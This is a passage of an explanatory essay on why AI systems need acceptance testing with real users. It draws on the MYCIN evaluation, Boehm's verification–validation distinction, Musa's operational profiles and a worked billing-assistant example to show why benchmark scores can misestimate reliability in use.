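# User Validation of AI Systems: Why Laboratory Tests Need Acceptance Testing with Real Users

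## What user validation is and how it differs from a laboratory test

User validation checks whether a system does what its intended users need, in the conditions in which they will use it. Evaluators either watch these users work with the system or study evidence of their use. Software engineers have long done something similar as part of acceptance testing, which customers use to decide whether to accept a system. AI systems are far more often evaluated in the laboratory, where a tester chooses the inputs and conditions, runs the system and scores the output, usually with no intended user present. Good laboratory results do not guarantee that anyone will be able to use the system or want to. A well-documented example from medicine dates from almost fifty years ago.

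### The case of MYCIN

MYCIN was an expert system, a program that reasons with rules drawn from human specialists. A group at Stanford University built it in the 1970s to advise doctors on which antibiotics to give patients with serious infections. The doctor typed answers to a series of questions about the patient at a terminal and got back a recommended treatment.

*The Problem of Evaluation*, a book chapter on the project, describes three tests of that advice. In the first two, specialists reviewed 15 cases of blood infection and approved of about 75% of MYCIN's recommendations. The developers found this hard to interpret because the reviewers knew that the advice came from a computer and seemed to judge it more harshly than they would have judged a colleague's. Also, no one knew what score a good human consultant would have received from the same reviewers.

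The third test, first published in 1979, dealt with both problems. *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, by Yu, Fagan and colleagues, explains that a physician who did not know MYCIN's methods picked ten difficult meningitis cases from hospital records. The researchers ran MYCIN on a clinical summary of each case and gave the same summaries to five Stanford specialists in infectious disease, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student. Including the treatment the hospital had actually given, each case had ten prescriptions. Eight outside specialists rated them all, in random order and a uniform format, without knowing that a computer had written any of them.

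Each prescriber received 80 ratings, and a prescription passed if the rater thought it equivalent to his own choice or an acceptable alternative. MYCIN passed 52 times, or 65%. The five Stanford specialists averaged 55.5%, the best of them scored 62.5%, and the student scored 30%. MYCIN and three of the five specialists covered the treatable infection in all ten cases. MYCIN passed only two more ratings than the best specialist, and the study had only ten cases, so it is fairer to say that the program matched the specialists than that it beat them. Yu and colleagues left open whether practising physicians would accept MYCIN and whether it would change patient care.

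Doctors never used MYCIN in routine care. Its developers had meant to try it on hospital wards but never did, according to *Major Lessons from This Work*, and they had stopped work on its medical knowledge in 1978, before the blind results were published. This was partly because two of the medical experts were leaving Stanford, money for extending the program was hard to find, and the researchers had grown more interested in its shortcomings as computer science. But *Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems* attributes the decision mainly to the developers' expectation that doctors would reject the program for mundane reasons, however good its advice. Most physicians seemed content with how they already chose antibiotics. One who did want help would have had to find a free terminal, log on and answer a string of questions, many of them about laboratory results that other Stanford computers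 already held. When the shared machine was busy, a consultation could take between half an hour and an hour. The developers do not mention legal liability, a common explanation for MYCIN's fate, among their reasons.

This is weaker evidence than the blind study, because the developers were predicting a rejection that they never observed. Their next system, ONCOCIN, lends the prediction some support. It advised on chemotherapy, and before building it the group studied how information moved through the Stanford oncology clinic. ONCOCIN replaced a form that doctors had filled in by hand, and a session lasted five to seven minutes. Doctors in the clinic began using it on a limited scale in May 1981.

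### Verification and validation

Software engineers already had words for the gap between MYCIN's ratings and its usefulness on a ward. *Requirements Engineering for Software and Systems*, a textbook, credits the engineer Barry Boehm with two well-known questions: "am I building the product right?" for verification, and "am I building the right product?" for validation. Engineers verify a system by checking it against its written specification, whether or not the specification is any good, and validate it by checking it against the need the specification is meant to capture.

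Electropedia's *validation* (2024), an entry in an online vocabulary of electrical engineering, adapts its wording from the quality-management standard ISO 9000. It defines validation as confirming, with objective evidence, that a system fulfils the requirements for "a specific intended use or application". A tester can therefore validate a system only for a stated use, and a new use needs new evidence. According to a note to the entry, the conditions of use may be real or simulated. User validation is narrower because it requires the intended users themselves or evidence of what they did.

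Usage is less consistent than the two questions suggest. Boehm's formal definition from 1984, reproduced in lecture slides from UC Irvine, describes validation as a check of finished software against the "software requirements". If those requirements are wrong, a program can meet them all and still be the wrong product. NASA partly addresses this problem in its software handbook by validating the requirements too, before main development begins.

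Boehm (1979) argued in *Software Engineering* that an engineer who turns an arbitrary specification into a correct program has not met the full responsibility of the job, which includes making sure that the result is useful to people. In one of his examples, the programmers of an order-processing system followed the best methods of the day but spent too little effort on what the system was for. It turned out slower, more error-prone and more frustrating than the cumbersome manual procedure it replaced. He also mentioned medical information systems so far from what doctors would accept that their owners scrapped them outright.

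The same distinction applies to a large language model (LLM), an AI system trained on text that answers requests in ordinary language. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, works through the example of an assistant that handles customers' billing disputes. The assistant reads a restricted summary of the customer's account and the company's policy documents, answers questions and can recommend passing the case to a member of staff, but it cannot change anything in the account. Each dispute is one conversation, which ends when the customer gets an adequate answer, is passed to a human, gives up or reaches a length limit. The serious failures Zhao lists include materially wrong advice about a bill, disclosure of private account information and a false report that the dispute is settled.

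Verifying this assistant would mean checking, for instance, that it cannot alter accounts and that it reads only the summary. Validating it would mean finding out whether people with a disputed bill learn what they owe or reach someone who can help. An engineer can fully specify the limits on account access, but it is much harder to specify what customers will type, what they will leave out and how they will interpret the reply.

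### Acceptance testing

Acceptance testing is testing that supports a decision to accept or reject a system for a stated use. The parties agree beforehand on acceptance criteria, the thresholds that the evidence must meet, and then compare the results with them. Suppose that a company is buying the billing assistant from a vendor. The usual forms would look like this:

- User acceptance testing: intended users, or people who stand in for them, work through realistic tasks, such as disputing a duplicate charge from the first message to the last.
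- Operational acceptance testing: the company checks that it can keep the service running, with backups, trained staff, maintenance and security procedures in place.
- Contract acceptance testing: the company compares the assistant with the terms that it and the vendor signed. A regulatory version compares it with legal and safety standards.
- Alpha testing: the vendor's own staff use the assistant at the vendor's site before any outsider does.
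- Beta testing: a group of outside customers use it in their own surroundings and report back before general release.

Only some of this is validation. A contract test is mostly verification, since the contract is the specification. Even a user acceptance test can leave out the users, because the person who works through the tasks and signs off is often the client or a subject expert. The billing assistant's client is the company, but its users are people at home with a bill that looks wrong. A billing manager knows the tariff and the names of the charges, and will describe a dispute in terms few customers would think of.

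Real users also do things that developers have not tried. Boehm collected project accounts from his students, one of whom called an acceptance test "a disaster". The users had tried some of the more exotic options and the system broke down. Afterwards the developers struggled to get the users to believe anything they said about the system.

#### Finding faults and deciding whether to accept

A tester may run a system to find faults to repair, or to decide whether it is fit to use. Zhao calls the first kind debug testing and compares the two with learning to drive. In practice sessions, an instructor deliberately repeats the manoeuvres that the learner does badly. In the driving examination, an examiner follows a set protocol and decides whether the candidate may drive. If a learner stalls ten times during an hour of hill starts, that does not show how often he would stall on the way to work.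 Zhao points out that the route of a driving examination is not a statistical sample of everyday driving either. Acceptance testing of a system's reliability also needs a justified link between the test cases and real use. Testers make that link through an operational profile, which lists the requests and conditions that the system will meet and the probability of each.

The two purposes call for different cases because a system's fault count is a poor guide to how often it fails. Zhao cites a study by Adams of nine large IBM software products, in which about a third of the observed faults would each cause a failure only about once in 5,000 years of running. As an illustration, repairing 100 such faults would prevent 100 ÷ 5,000 = 0.02 failures a year, while repairing one fault that causes a failure every five years would prevent 0.2, ten times as many. A team that counted repaired faults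 would rate the first job 100 times more productive.

A single test campaign can serve both purposes if the testers plan for it. They can test failure-prone cases more often than those cases occur in real use, then weight the results by the cases' real frequency. The difficult part is knowing that frequency. The blind study of MYCIN had no such weights. Yu and colleagues deliberately chose varied, hard cases because they feared that ten consecutive admissions would not have challenged either the program or the physicians. They thought that the raters would have agreed more on routine cases. This choice made the study a demanding test of MYCIN's knowledge, but the 65% figure does not estimate how often a specialist would have approved of its advice in ordinary ward use.

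#### Acceptance as a decision and acceptance as willingness

The word "acceptance" is also ambiguous. In acceptance testing it means a formal decision that a system is fit for a stated use, but in research on why people take up new technology it means their willingness to use it. The best-known theory in that research is the technology acceptance model, which the information-systems researcher Fred Davis developed in the 1980s. It explains people's intention to use a system mainly by whether they believe it will help them do their work (perceived usefulness) and take little effort to use (perceived ease of use). By its developers' account, MYCIN would have done badly on both.

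User acceptance and formal acceptance can each occur without the other. Customers may like a billing assistant that is fluent and quick but wrong about late fees. A company may formally accept an accurate assistant and then find that callers immediately ask for a human. The formal decision should therefore take users' willingness into account, but that willingness is a poor substitute for the decision.

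MYCIN's developers came to treat laboratory testing and user validation as separate stages. *The Problem of Evaluation* sets out nine steps for building an expert system. Step four is a structured evaluation of performance, and step five is a structured evaluation of "acceptability to users" in the setting where those users work. The developers reason that if a program passes step four and fails step five, the cause must be something other than the quality of its decisions, such as the wording of its questions or the equipment. They added that, at the time, essentially no expert system had been formally evaluated at step five. Four decades later, in *Role of evaluation throughout the life cycle of biomedical and health AI*, Shortliffe (2023), who had designed the first test of MYCIN, recommended much the same order for medical AI. He would have developers start in the laboratory and then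 move to real clinics, where they should find out whether clinicians use the system and whether it ever changes their decisions. Until it does, he sees no point in asking whether patients have benefited.

### What a laboratory evaluation consists of

Most published evidence about AI systems comes from the fourth of those nine steps. Researchers usually use a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, to compare systems under the same conditions. The tester fixes a version of the model and its settings, runs it on every task, scores each output and averages the scores. Scoring is simple when each task has one right answer, as in MMLU, a widely used set of multiple-choice exam questions. Open-ended answers need judges, either people or another language model. Zhao notes that model judges can favour an answer for its position, its length or its resemblance to their own output.

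Some evaluations are open to the public. On Chatbot Arena, visitors type whatever they like, compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for one. But the votes reflect the preferences of whoever happens to visit, and these visitors are not there as customers with a task to complete, such as settling a bill.

Zhao accepts that developers need benchmarks to compare models, catch new versions that have become worse and find weaknesses. A benchmark whose tasks match the intended use can also contribute to a decision to accept a system. Many popular benchmarks, however, consist of hard tasks chosen to expose weaknesses, which makes them more like driving practice than a driving test. For Zhao, a benchmark score summarises how a model behaved on selected tasks under a scoring procedure. Reliability in use concerns how likely the service is to fail particular users in future, so inferring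 it from the score requires an argument.

A laboratory evaluation of the billing assistant might have a panel of billing experts grade its replies to 500 written disputes, each with an account summary and a model answer. It would show whether the assistant can interpret the company's policies, and it would be cheap to repeat after every update. However, the disputes would be complete and clearly worded, and nobody would misread a reply, lose patience or forget to mention that last month's payment had bounced. In the blind study of MYCIN, the researchers likewise ran each consultation from a summary that already combined the history, examination and laboratory results. On a ward, a doctor would have had to type all that in while the patient waited, and the specialists' ratings could not account for that extra work.

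## User profiles and environment variables: describing use before testing it

The intended conditions of use must be written down before a system can be tested in them. A well-established way to do this is the operational profile, which John Musa, who managed software projects at AT&T's Bell Labs, developed with colleagues in the 1980s. Musa (1996) explains in *The Operational Profile* that they wanted to make testing as realistic as possible, so that reliability measurements would reflect how people used the system.

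### Musa's operational profile

The full method came a few years later. Musa (1993), in *Operational profiles in software-reliability engineering*, works from the people who buy a system down to the tasks that the program runs. His later teaching example, Fone Follower, makes the steps easier to follow. Musa (1999), in *How Testers Can Use a Software Reliability Engineering Maturity Model*, adapted it from a real AT&T project. A subscriber calls the service and enters the phone numbers where he expects to be at different times, and the service forwards his voice and fax calls there. If nobody picks up a voice call, the service tries his pager, if he has one, and then voice mail. The five steps are:

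1. Customer profile: the tester groups the organisations or people who acquire the system and estimates each group's share. Telephone companies buy Fone Follower and sell the service on to businesses and individuals.
2. User profile: the tester groups the people who operate the system, who are often not the ones who bought it, and works out each group's share of use. Fone Follower's users include subscribers and system administrators.
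3. System-mode profile: the tester separates the ways of running the system that need their own tests, such as normal call handling and maintenance, and estimates how much use falls in each.
4. Functional profile: for each mode, the tester lists what users want the system to do and how often they want it. Environment variables enter here. They are conditions outside the user's request that can change the result, such as how busy the telephone network is.
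5. Operational profile: the tester replaces each function with the operations that the finished program carries out, one at a time, and gives each operation a probability. A single function may become several operations.

Probabilities multiply from one step to the next. Suppose that staff of business subscribers account for 30% of all use, and that 20% of what they do is change forwarding numbers. That request from that group then makes up 0.30 × 0.20 = 6% of all use. Musa's finished profile for Fone Follower has eleven operations:

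| Operation | Probability |
|---|---|
| Voice call, no pager, answered | 0.18 |
| Voice call, no pager, not answered | 0.17 |
| Voice call, pager, answered | 0.17 |
| Fax call | 0.15 |
| Voice call, pager, answered after a page | 0.12 |
| Voice call, pager, not answered after a page | 0.10 |
| Subscriber enters forwarding numbers | 0.10 |
| System audits part of its number database | 0.009 |
| Add a subscriber | 0.0005 |
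| Delete a subscriber | 0.0005 |
| Recover from a hardware failure | 0.000001 |

The five voice operations make up 74% of use, and to a caller they are all just phone calls. The program takes a different path depending on whether the subscriber has a pager and whether anyone answers. The caller chooses neither condition and may not know about them.

The table mainly serves to allocate test cases. Musa gave 15% of them to fax calls, in line with the profile. When he retold the example for StickyMinds in *More Reliable Software Faster and Cheaper*, fax calls got 17%, or 85 of 500 cases. He had changed details of the real project to protect confidential data, so neither figure can be taken as a record of actual traffic.

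Allocating test cases strictly in proportion to use can miss rare but critical operations. Recovery from a hardware failure happens once in a million operations, so a set of 500 cases would almost certainly leave it out, although a service that cannot recover is useless to everyone. Musa therefore adjusted the shares for how critical each operation was. In their lecture slides, *An Introduction to Software Reliability Engineering* (2014), Musa and Williams advise testers to run every operation at least once unless it is both very rare and not critical.

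The same slides show how a profile can direct repair work. A system has two operations, A with 90% of use and B with 10%, and each contains ten faults that take an hour apiece to find and fix. A team that splits ten hours equally leaves five faults in each operation, which the slides weight by use as 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 5 = 5. A team that follows the profile spends nine hours on A and one on B, which leaves 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 9 = 1.8. Spending all ten hours on A would leave 0.1 × 10 = 1, so dividing time in proportion to use is not optimal on these assumptions, though it is a sensible rule when the team does not know where the faults are.

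By then Musa had simplified the procedure. In the version that he and Williams teach, the tester identifies who or what starts each operation, lists the operations, and has at least one expert for each type of initiator review the list. The tester then finds out how often each operation occurs and divides each rate by the total to get a probability. The procedure still uses customer and user groups, but as a way of finding the initiators. Another of Musa's slides, *How is an Operational Profile Developed?* (1999), adds external systems, such as the telephone network, and the system itself as initiators, which a list of people would miss. According to the slides, the work takes about half a staff hour per operation, for a list of between 20 and several hundred operations.

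Musa reported that customer-reported problems fell by a factor of ten and system testing time halved between two releases of an AT&T switching system. This is encouraging evidence that engineers found profiles workable on a large project, but much weaker evidence of how much the profile itself contributed. Other things also changed between the releases, and Musa sold courses in the method.

### A checklist for the context of use

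A list of operations with probabilities leaves out a good deal of what matters to a person using a system. ISO 9241-11, the international standard on usability, approaches the matter from the user's side. It treats usability as something a product has only in a particular context of use, which consists of the users, their goals and tasks, the resources they have, and the surroundings in which they work. The standard gives no probabilities, but it works well as a checklist. For the billing assistant, a tester might ask:

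| Part of the context | Questions for the billing assistant |
|---|---|
| Users | Who writes to it? Have they disputed a bill before, and how well do they read? |
| Goals | Do they want a corrected bill, an explanation or more time to pay? |
| Tasks | Must they find an old bill, describe a charge or answer questions about payments? |
| Resources | Do they have the bill, a bank statement, enough time and someone to help? |
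| Technical surroundings | What device and connection do they use? How recent is the account summary? |
| Physical surroundings | Are they at a desk or on a bus, in noise or in poor light? |
| Social and cultural surroundings | Is a relative reading along? Are they embarrassed about a debt? |
| Organizational surroundings | When are staff available to take over, and what refunds may they grant? |

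Some answers define user groups and others define environment variables. A tester who started from the software's list of functions would probably have thought of the device but missed a customer's embarrassment, which may lead the customer to leave out the fact that explains the bill.

### Gathering the facts

Musa thought engineers new to the method worried too much about where the probabilities would come from. In the StickyMinds article, he observed that the business side of a company often has usage data that its engineers do not know about, because managers seldom approve a new product without an estimate of how much customers will use it. Musa and Williams suggest looking at data from an earlier release or a similar system, checking logs and business records, and asking people in marketing. If none of these sources provides the data, experts can estimate the rates by the Delphi method,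 in which each expert gives an estimate separately, sees a summary of the others' estimates, and revises.

This confidence came from telephone systems, where the equipment could count calls and the possible operations were known. A company introducing its first billing assistant knows how many calls its helpline gets but has little idea what those customers will type into a chat window. It will need several kinds of evidence, because each kind has gaps.

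Interviews take little time and help explain people's motives. Billing staff can list the common disputes in an hour, and customers can say what they were trying to do, which logs don't record. Neither group is good at estimating how often things happen, since people remember one furious caller better than forty routine ones. Site visits and observation reveal details nobody thinks to mention, such as a customer who keeps her bills in a drawer and photographs them because she has no online account. ONCOCIN's developers did something similar when they studied their clinic before building the system. But an observer can sit with only a few dozen people, will seldom see rare events, and may make the people being observed more patient than usual.

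A survey reaches thousands of customers and can estimate proportions for a whole population. But it misses people who do not reply, who are likely to include those with little time or little command of the language, and it records what people believe they do, which may differ from what they do. Records from an earlier system give real counts, but only of requests that system could handle, sorted into categories chosen for another purpose. A customer who hung up after twenty minutes on hold appears in the helpline's records as a short call with no dispute. Logs of the assistant itself, from a trial or a previous release, preserve customers' exact words. They do not show whether a customer was on a bus or had a relative helping. They also do not show whether a customer who stopped replying got what he needed or gave up.

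Testers can reasonably take shares from records and logs, use interviews to check that the categories mean what the testers think they mean, and use visits to find the environment variables. Zhao points out that even then, records of use remain incomplete in ways that more of the same data will not fix.

Privacy is one limit on how detailed a user profile can be. Conversations about bills contain names, addresses and details of debts, so a company may be allowed to keep only coarse categories for a short time. This restriction weakens the profile most for very small groups, where it is already least reliable, because even a count can identify a person.

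Usage estimates for small groups are unreliable. If a group accounts for 0.5% of 2,000 logged conversations, the tester has ten conversations from it. Suppose six of the ten concern late fees, against 16% of conversations overall. The group's true share could be 60%, or the high figure could be due to chance. Zhao suggests partial pooling, which pulls the estimate for a small group towards the overall figure. In a simple version, the tester counts the overall figure as if it were worth 20 extra conversations and gets (6 + 20 × 0.16) ÷ (10 + 20), or about 31%. The 20 imaginary conversations matter less as real data accumulate. Pooling understates a real difference until enough data have come in, so the tester should report the uncertainty along with the estimate.

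Feedback is also selective. If 10% of customers who dispute a late fee press the "not helpful" button, and 2% of other customers do, late fees would produce 0.016 ÷ (0.016 + 0.0168), or nearly half, of the complaints, although they make up 16% of conversations. A team that built its profile from the complaints would test late fees about three times as often as they come up in conversations. It could still use the complaints to look for faults.

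### A profile for the billing assistant

The following profile describes one month's billing disputes at an imaginary company, and all its figures are invented. Its unit is a whole conversation, as in Zhao.

The conversations fall into four user groups: regular payers (55%), customers in arrears or on a payment plan (20%), new customers in their first three months (15%), and people acting for someone else, such as a son handling his mother's account (10%). A person can fit more than one description, so the tester needs a rule that assigns each conversation to a single group. Here, anyone acting for another person goes into that group, and the remaining customers in arrears count as such even if they are new. The groups also guide recruitment for later tests, which matters in fields where a regulator such as the US Food and Drug Administration expects participants to represent the intended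 users.

The tester estimates how often each request occurs within each group. The table gives these shares and, in brackets, the number of cases each request would receive in a set of 400.

| Group | Bill higher than expected | Payment missing or taken twice | Late fee | Refund not received | Something else |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular payers (220) | 45% (99) | 20% (44) | 10% (22) | 15% (33) | 10% (22) |
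| In arrears (80) | 20% (16) | 25% (20) | 40% (32) | 5% (4) | 10% (8) |
| New customers (60) | 60% (36) | 10% (6) | 5% (3) | 5% (3) | 20% (12) |
| Acting for someone else (40) | 40% (16) | 20% (8) | 20% (8) | 10% (4) | 10% (4) |
| All (400) | 42% (167) | 20% (78) | 16% (65) | 11% (44) | 12% (46) |

The environment variables, with their shares of all conversations, are:

- Device: phone 70%, computer 30%.
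- Language: the company's main language 82%, another language 13%, a mixture 5%.
- Form of the bill: the customer describes it in 85% of conversations and sends a photograph in 15%.
- Time pressure: in 10% of conversations a payment deadline or disconnection is less than two days away.
- Account summary: up to date in 92%, missing a recent payment in 8%.
- Earlier contact: 25% of customers have already raised the same dispute.

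The tester can't draw cases from these overall shares alone, because the variables depend on the groups. The 10% under time pressure might be made up of 38% of customers in arrears and 3% of everyone else (0.20 × 0.38 + 0.80 × 0.03 = 0.10). The set has 32 cases of customers in arrears who dispute a late fee. About three of them would involve a deadline if the tester applied the overall 10%, compared with about twelve at the group's 38%.

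To draw a case, then, the tester takes a group and a request from the table, draws each environment variable using that group's shares, and writes down the result. Three cases might look like this:

- A regular payer on her phone wants to know why this month's bill is higher than the last. She is in no hurry and the account summary is up to date.
- A customer in arrears disputes a late fee the day before disconnection. He sends a photograph of the reminder, and the account summary does not yet show the payment he made yesterday.
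- A daughter acting for her father asks on a computer about a refund, in a mixture of two languages. She has asked once already.

A wrong answer would hurt the man facing disconnection more than any other customer, but his combination of a deadline and a missing payment is rare. If the state of the account summary does not depend on the deadline, about 3% of late-fee cases in his group (0.38 × 0.08) involve both. With 32 such cases, the chance that none has both is about 37%. The tester should deliberately add cases like his and weight the results to account for their rarity.

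### What language models make harder

Within each operation, Musa's testers sorted possible inputs into equivalence classes, sets of values that the program processes in the same way, and picked an example from each. One class for fax calls was forwarding numbers in the local calling area. An engineer who knew the program could expect it to handle every local number correctly if it handled one correctly, so the testers did not have to try them all.

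Nobody can sort messages to a language model this way with the same assurance. One customer disputes a late fee with "why extra 12 quid???" and another with three polite paragraphs and a pasted bill. A human clerk would give both the same answer, but a model may not. Zhao cites an experiment by Sclar and colleagues in which the accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B, one of Meta's open models, varied by up to 76 percentage points between prompt formats with the same meaning. That is the largest gap they found in an older model, and it does not measure how often a customer's wording would cause a failure. But the experiment shows that requests in the same cell of a table can differ in ways that matter.

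Zhao proposes describing use in two layers. The operational profile gives the probability of each request, and a second distribution gives the probability of each combination of wording, layout, language and attachments for that request. A tester could estimate the second distribution from messages that customers rewrote, from different phrasings of the same complaint in the logs, or by asking people to write their own messages for a given case. Generating a hundred paraphrases with another model is easier, but it doesn't show how often customers write that way, and some paraphrases may change the request without anyone noticing.

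Conversations are also hard to profile because each customer message depends on the assistant's previous reply. Musa's operations are more separate, since each returns control to the system when it is complete, and the next can begin. TMAP, a software-testing method, describes a profile as the chance that a user takes a given action when the system is in a given condition, and a tester could apply this to conversations. After a clear explanation, perhaps 70% of customers leave and 20% ask about the next bill; after a request for an invoice number, a third might abandon the dispute. But the assistant's replies are part of the condition, so the profile depends partly on the system under test. If the company changes the assistant, it cannot simply replay last year's conversations, because those customers were responding to the old version. This is a good reason to treat the whole conversation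 as the unit and describe only the customer's situation at the start.

Including several languages makes the table much larger. Four groups, five requests, three language conditions and five other variables with two values each give 4 × 5 × 3 × 32 = 1,920 combinations, far more than the 400 cases. Most combinations with less common languages will have no cases. Cases translated from the main language can fill these combinations, but they do not reproduce how customers write when they switch language halfway through a sentence or use the local name for a charge.

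Use also changes over time. A price rise would make disputes about higher bills more common within a week. Customers learn what the assistant is good at and stop asking it for anything else, or they discover that it will help with something nobody planned for.

#### Ranges, dates and triggers

Zhao proposes that when the evidence does not support one precise set of probabilities, testers should keep a range of plausible profiles. In one evaluation, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one set of reading-comprehension questions and 55.2% on another. When the researchers changed only the assumed mix of the two, using mixes they had invented for illustration, the model's estimated reliability changed substantially. As a plain weighted average, the score would be about 73% with equal shares and 84% if four questions in five came from the easier set. A tester who knows only that the easier set's true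 share is between half and four-fifths should report 73% to 84%, and a cautious buyer would base the decision on the lower end. A wide range may not support any decision, but the tester can use it to identify which share to measure next.

Zhao would also date every profile and store it with its uncertainty estimates, the groups and conditions it fails to cover, and the changes that should prompt an update. For the billing assistant, those changes might be a new tariff, an added language, or a rise in "something else" from 12% to 20% of conversations. The date lets a tester see whether a drop in results came from a change in what customers asked, in the assistant, or in how judges scored it. He suggests light monitoring, periodic updates, and a fuller acceptance campaign after a major change, rather than a full new study for every release.

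Zhao would judge a profile by whether it helps to predict what happens in later use. He presents this as a research programme and has not tested the whole scheme on a real service, so a company that adopted it now would be relying more on the argument than on results. The need for such a check is old. The Bell Labs paper *Application of Software Reliability Modeling to Product Quality and Test Process* (1990) reports that a system's reliability in a beta test differed from what its engineers had expected, and attributes this to a difference between the operational profiles. This explanation is plausible, but a team can blame the profile for almost any failed prediction unless it wrote the profile down beforehand and then counted what users did.

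## Why a laboratory score does not carry over to use: the argument from theory

To predict how often a system will fail in use, a tester needs an operational profile and a failure rate for each type of request in it. The tester multiplies the probability that a user makes each type of request by the probability that the system fails on it, then adds up the results:

P(failure in use) = p₁f₁ + p₂f₂ + … + pₙfₙ

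Here pᵢ is the probability that the next request is of type i, and fᵢ is the probability that the system fails on a request of that type. Zhao gives a stricter version for ordinary software, in which each exact input either causes a failure or does not. A language model may answer the same message well on one run and badly on the next, so fᵢ has to average over repeated runs and over the different messages of that type.

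An overall laboratory score is the same kind of sum, but the tester's choice of cases sets the weights. Suppose a billing assistant handles three types of dispute. All the figures are invented.

| Type of dispute | Failure rate | Share of laboratory cases | Adds to laboratory rate | Share of real use | Adds to rate in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One charge on one bill | 1% | 70% | 0.70% | 40% | 0.40% |
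| Several bills | 5% | 25% | 1.25% | 35% | 1.75% |
| Several problems at once | 20% | 5% | 1.00% | 25% | 5.00% |
| All | | 100% | 2.95% | 100% | 7.15% |

The assistant handles each type of dispute as well in use as in the laboratory, but its overall failure rate is about 2.4 times as high in use. Nearly all of the difference comes from disputes that mix several problems, which are five times as common in use as in the test.

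A mismatch like this can also reverse a comparison. Suppose a rival assistant has failure rates of 3%, 4% and 8% on the same three types. It does worse than the first assistant in the laboratory, where it fails 3.5% of the time, but better in use, where it fails 4.6% of the time. A company that bought the assistant with the better laboratory score would give its customers over 50% more failures than if it had bought the rival.

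The difference matters more over many conversations. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) defines reliability as the probability that a model completes a given number of future tasks without a failure. If conversations are independent, the chance of 20 in a row without a failure is 0.9705²⁰, or about 55%, at the laboratory rate and 0.9285²⁰, or about 23%, at the rate in use.

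### Why counting faults does not measure reliability

Adams found faults in IBM's software that would each cause a failure about once in 5,000 years of use. These faults add almost nothing to a system's failure rate, because users hardly ever make the requests that trigger them.

A product that runs on 10,000 machines accumulates 10,000 years of use every year, so a fault that causes a failure once in 5,000 years of use would turn up about twice a year across all the machines. The vendor could therefore have a long list of faults while nearly every customer had a reliable product. Adams concluded that most of the benefit of preventive repairs came from removing a small number of faults with high failure rates, which users ran into early in a product's life. Repairs can also introduce new faults, so repairing a 5,000-year fault may do more harm than good.

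Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021) apply this argument to image classifiers and similar systems in *Detecting Operational Adversarial Examples for Reliable Deep Learning*. Researchers often test these systems by searching for adversarial examples, inputs with a small change that makes the system give a different answer. A team that spends its whole budget on collecting as many as possible may do little for users, who might never meet most of them. The paper proposes searching among the inputs that users are likely to supply. It is a research plan and reports no results. Zhao and colleagues also note that drawing test cases strictly in proportion to use is an inefficient way to find faults.

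The same caution applies to counts of failures in a language model. If testers find 100 messages that make the billing assistant fail in one quarter and 300 in the next, the assistant may have got worse, or the testers may have become better at finding failures.

### Five assumptions behind carrying a score over

Anyone who treats a laboratory score as a forecast of use is assuming that:

- the mix of requests in the test matches the mix in use;
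- the test words its requests as users would;
- the thing that the laboratory tested is the thing that people use;
- the system behaves the same way during a test as it does in use;
- a right answer leads the user to a right action.

Each has a reasonable defence, and some of the defences are strong.

### The mix of requests

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues did the study in which GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one set of reading questions and 55.2% on another. The first set, BoolQ, has yes/no questions about short passages, and the second, RACE-H, has multiple-choice questions at high-school level. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from Anthropic, scored 90.0% and 84.0%. The researchers assumed three different mixes of the two sets. As plain weighted averages, the results are roughly:

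| Share of RACE-H questions | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 87% | 89% |
| 51.7% | 72% | 87% |
| 90% | 59% | 85% |

HIP-LLM reports reliability as a range that allows for limited data and vague prior beliefs about the model. GPT-4o's estimated reliability depends almost entirely on the mix of requests, but the mix hardly affects the estimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5, because that model did about as well on both test sets. A mismatch between test and use therefore matters only to the extent that failure rates differ between types of request. In a simulation with a known true reliability of 58.6%, three simpler methods that weighted results by the size of each test set missed the true value by only 1.1 to 1.3 points.

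The 55.2% figure should be treated with some caution. Elsewhere in the paper, the researchers write that GPT-4o did better than two smaller models on RACE-H, although their table shows both scoring more than 25 points higher than GPT-4o. The arithmetic would work with any two unequal scores, but the paper is not a reliable guide to how well GPT-4o reads.

The best reply to worries about the mix of disputes is to reweight the results. A tester who kept separate failure rates for the three types of dispute could recalculate the overall rate as 7.15% instead of 2.95% without running another case, provided that the tester has a sound operational profile.

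The tester also needs enough cases of each type. A set of 400 cases with the laboratory mix contains only 20 disputes that combine several problems. If the assistant fails on four of them, a 95% confidence interval for its failure rate on such disputes runs from about 6% to 44%. These disputes make up a quarter of use, so that uncertainty alone means the overall failure rate could be anywhere from about 3.6% to 13.1%. The tester can easily reduce it by writing more cases of that type.

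Zhao points out that reweighting cannot help with requests that the test left out. Suppose 5% of real conversations are of an untested fourth type, and the other 95% fail at a rate of 7.15%. The overall failure rate could then be anywhere from 6.8%, if the assistant never fails on the fourth type, to 11.8%, if it always does.

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021) point out in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation* that accuracy on a test set estimates reliability in use only if the set represents use. Often it does not, because people tend to collect balanced amounts of data across categories. The paper's method divides all possible inputs into small cells and gives each one a failure rate and a probability of use. Even a toy task, classifying points in a square, took 62,500 cells, and messages to a billing assistant vary in far more ways. For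 cells with no data, the researchers took the classifier's own majority vote as the right answer, assuming that it did better than random guessing.

### The wording of requests

A tester can get the mix of disputes right and still word every case in a way few customers would. A language model may handle one wording well and another badly, so the failure rate for a type of request depends on how users tend to phrase it. Zhao uses the term local probabilistic robustness for the probability that a system meets the requirement across all the ways its users phrase the same request.

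Suppose the billing assistant fails on 2% of late-fee disputes written in full sentences and on 12% of those written in fragments. A laboratory that writes its test disputes only in full sentences will report a 2% failure rate. If 60% of customers write in fragments, the failure rate in use is 0.4 × 2% + 0.6 × 12% = 8%.

Testing paraphrases would be a good way to discover the 12%, but not the 60%. The test gives 3% if one paraphrase in ten is a fragment and 7% if half are.

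Paraphrases are also supposed to keep all the facts in the original message, and this limitation may matter more. Every paraphrase of "I paid on the 3rd and you charged me a late fee on the 5th" contains both dates, but a real customer may write only "why the late fee". The assistant then has to detect that the payment date is missing and ask for it. A tester can delete facts from the written cases, but only customers' own messages show which facts they tend to leave out.

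### The model and the product

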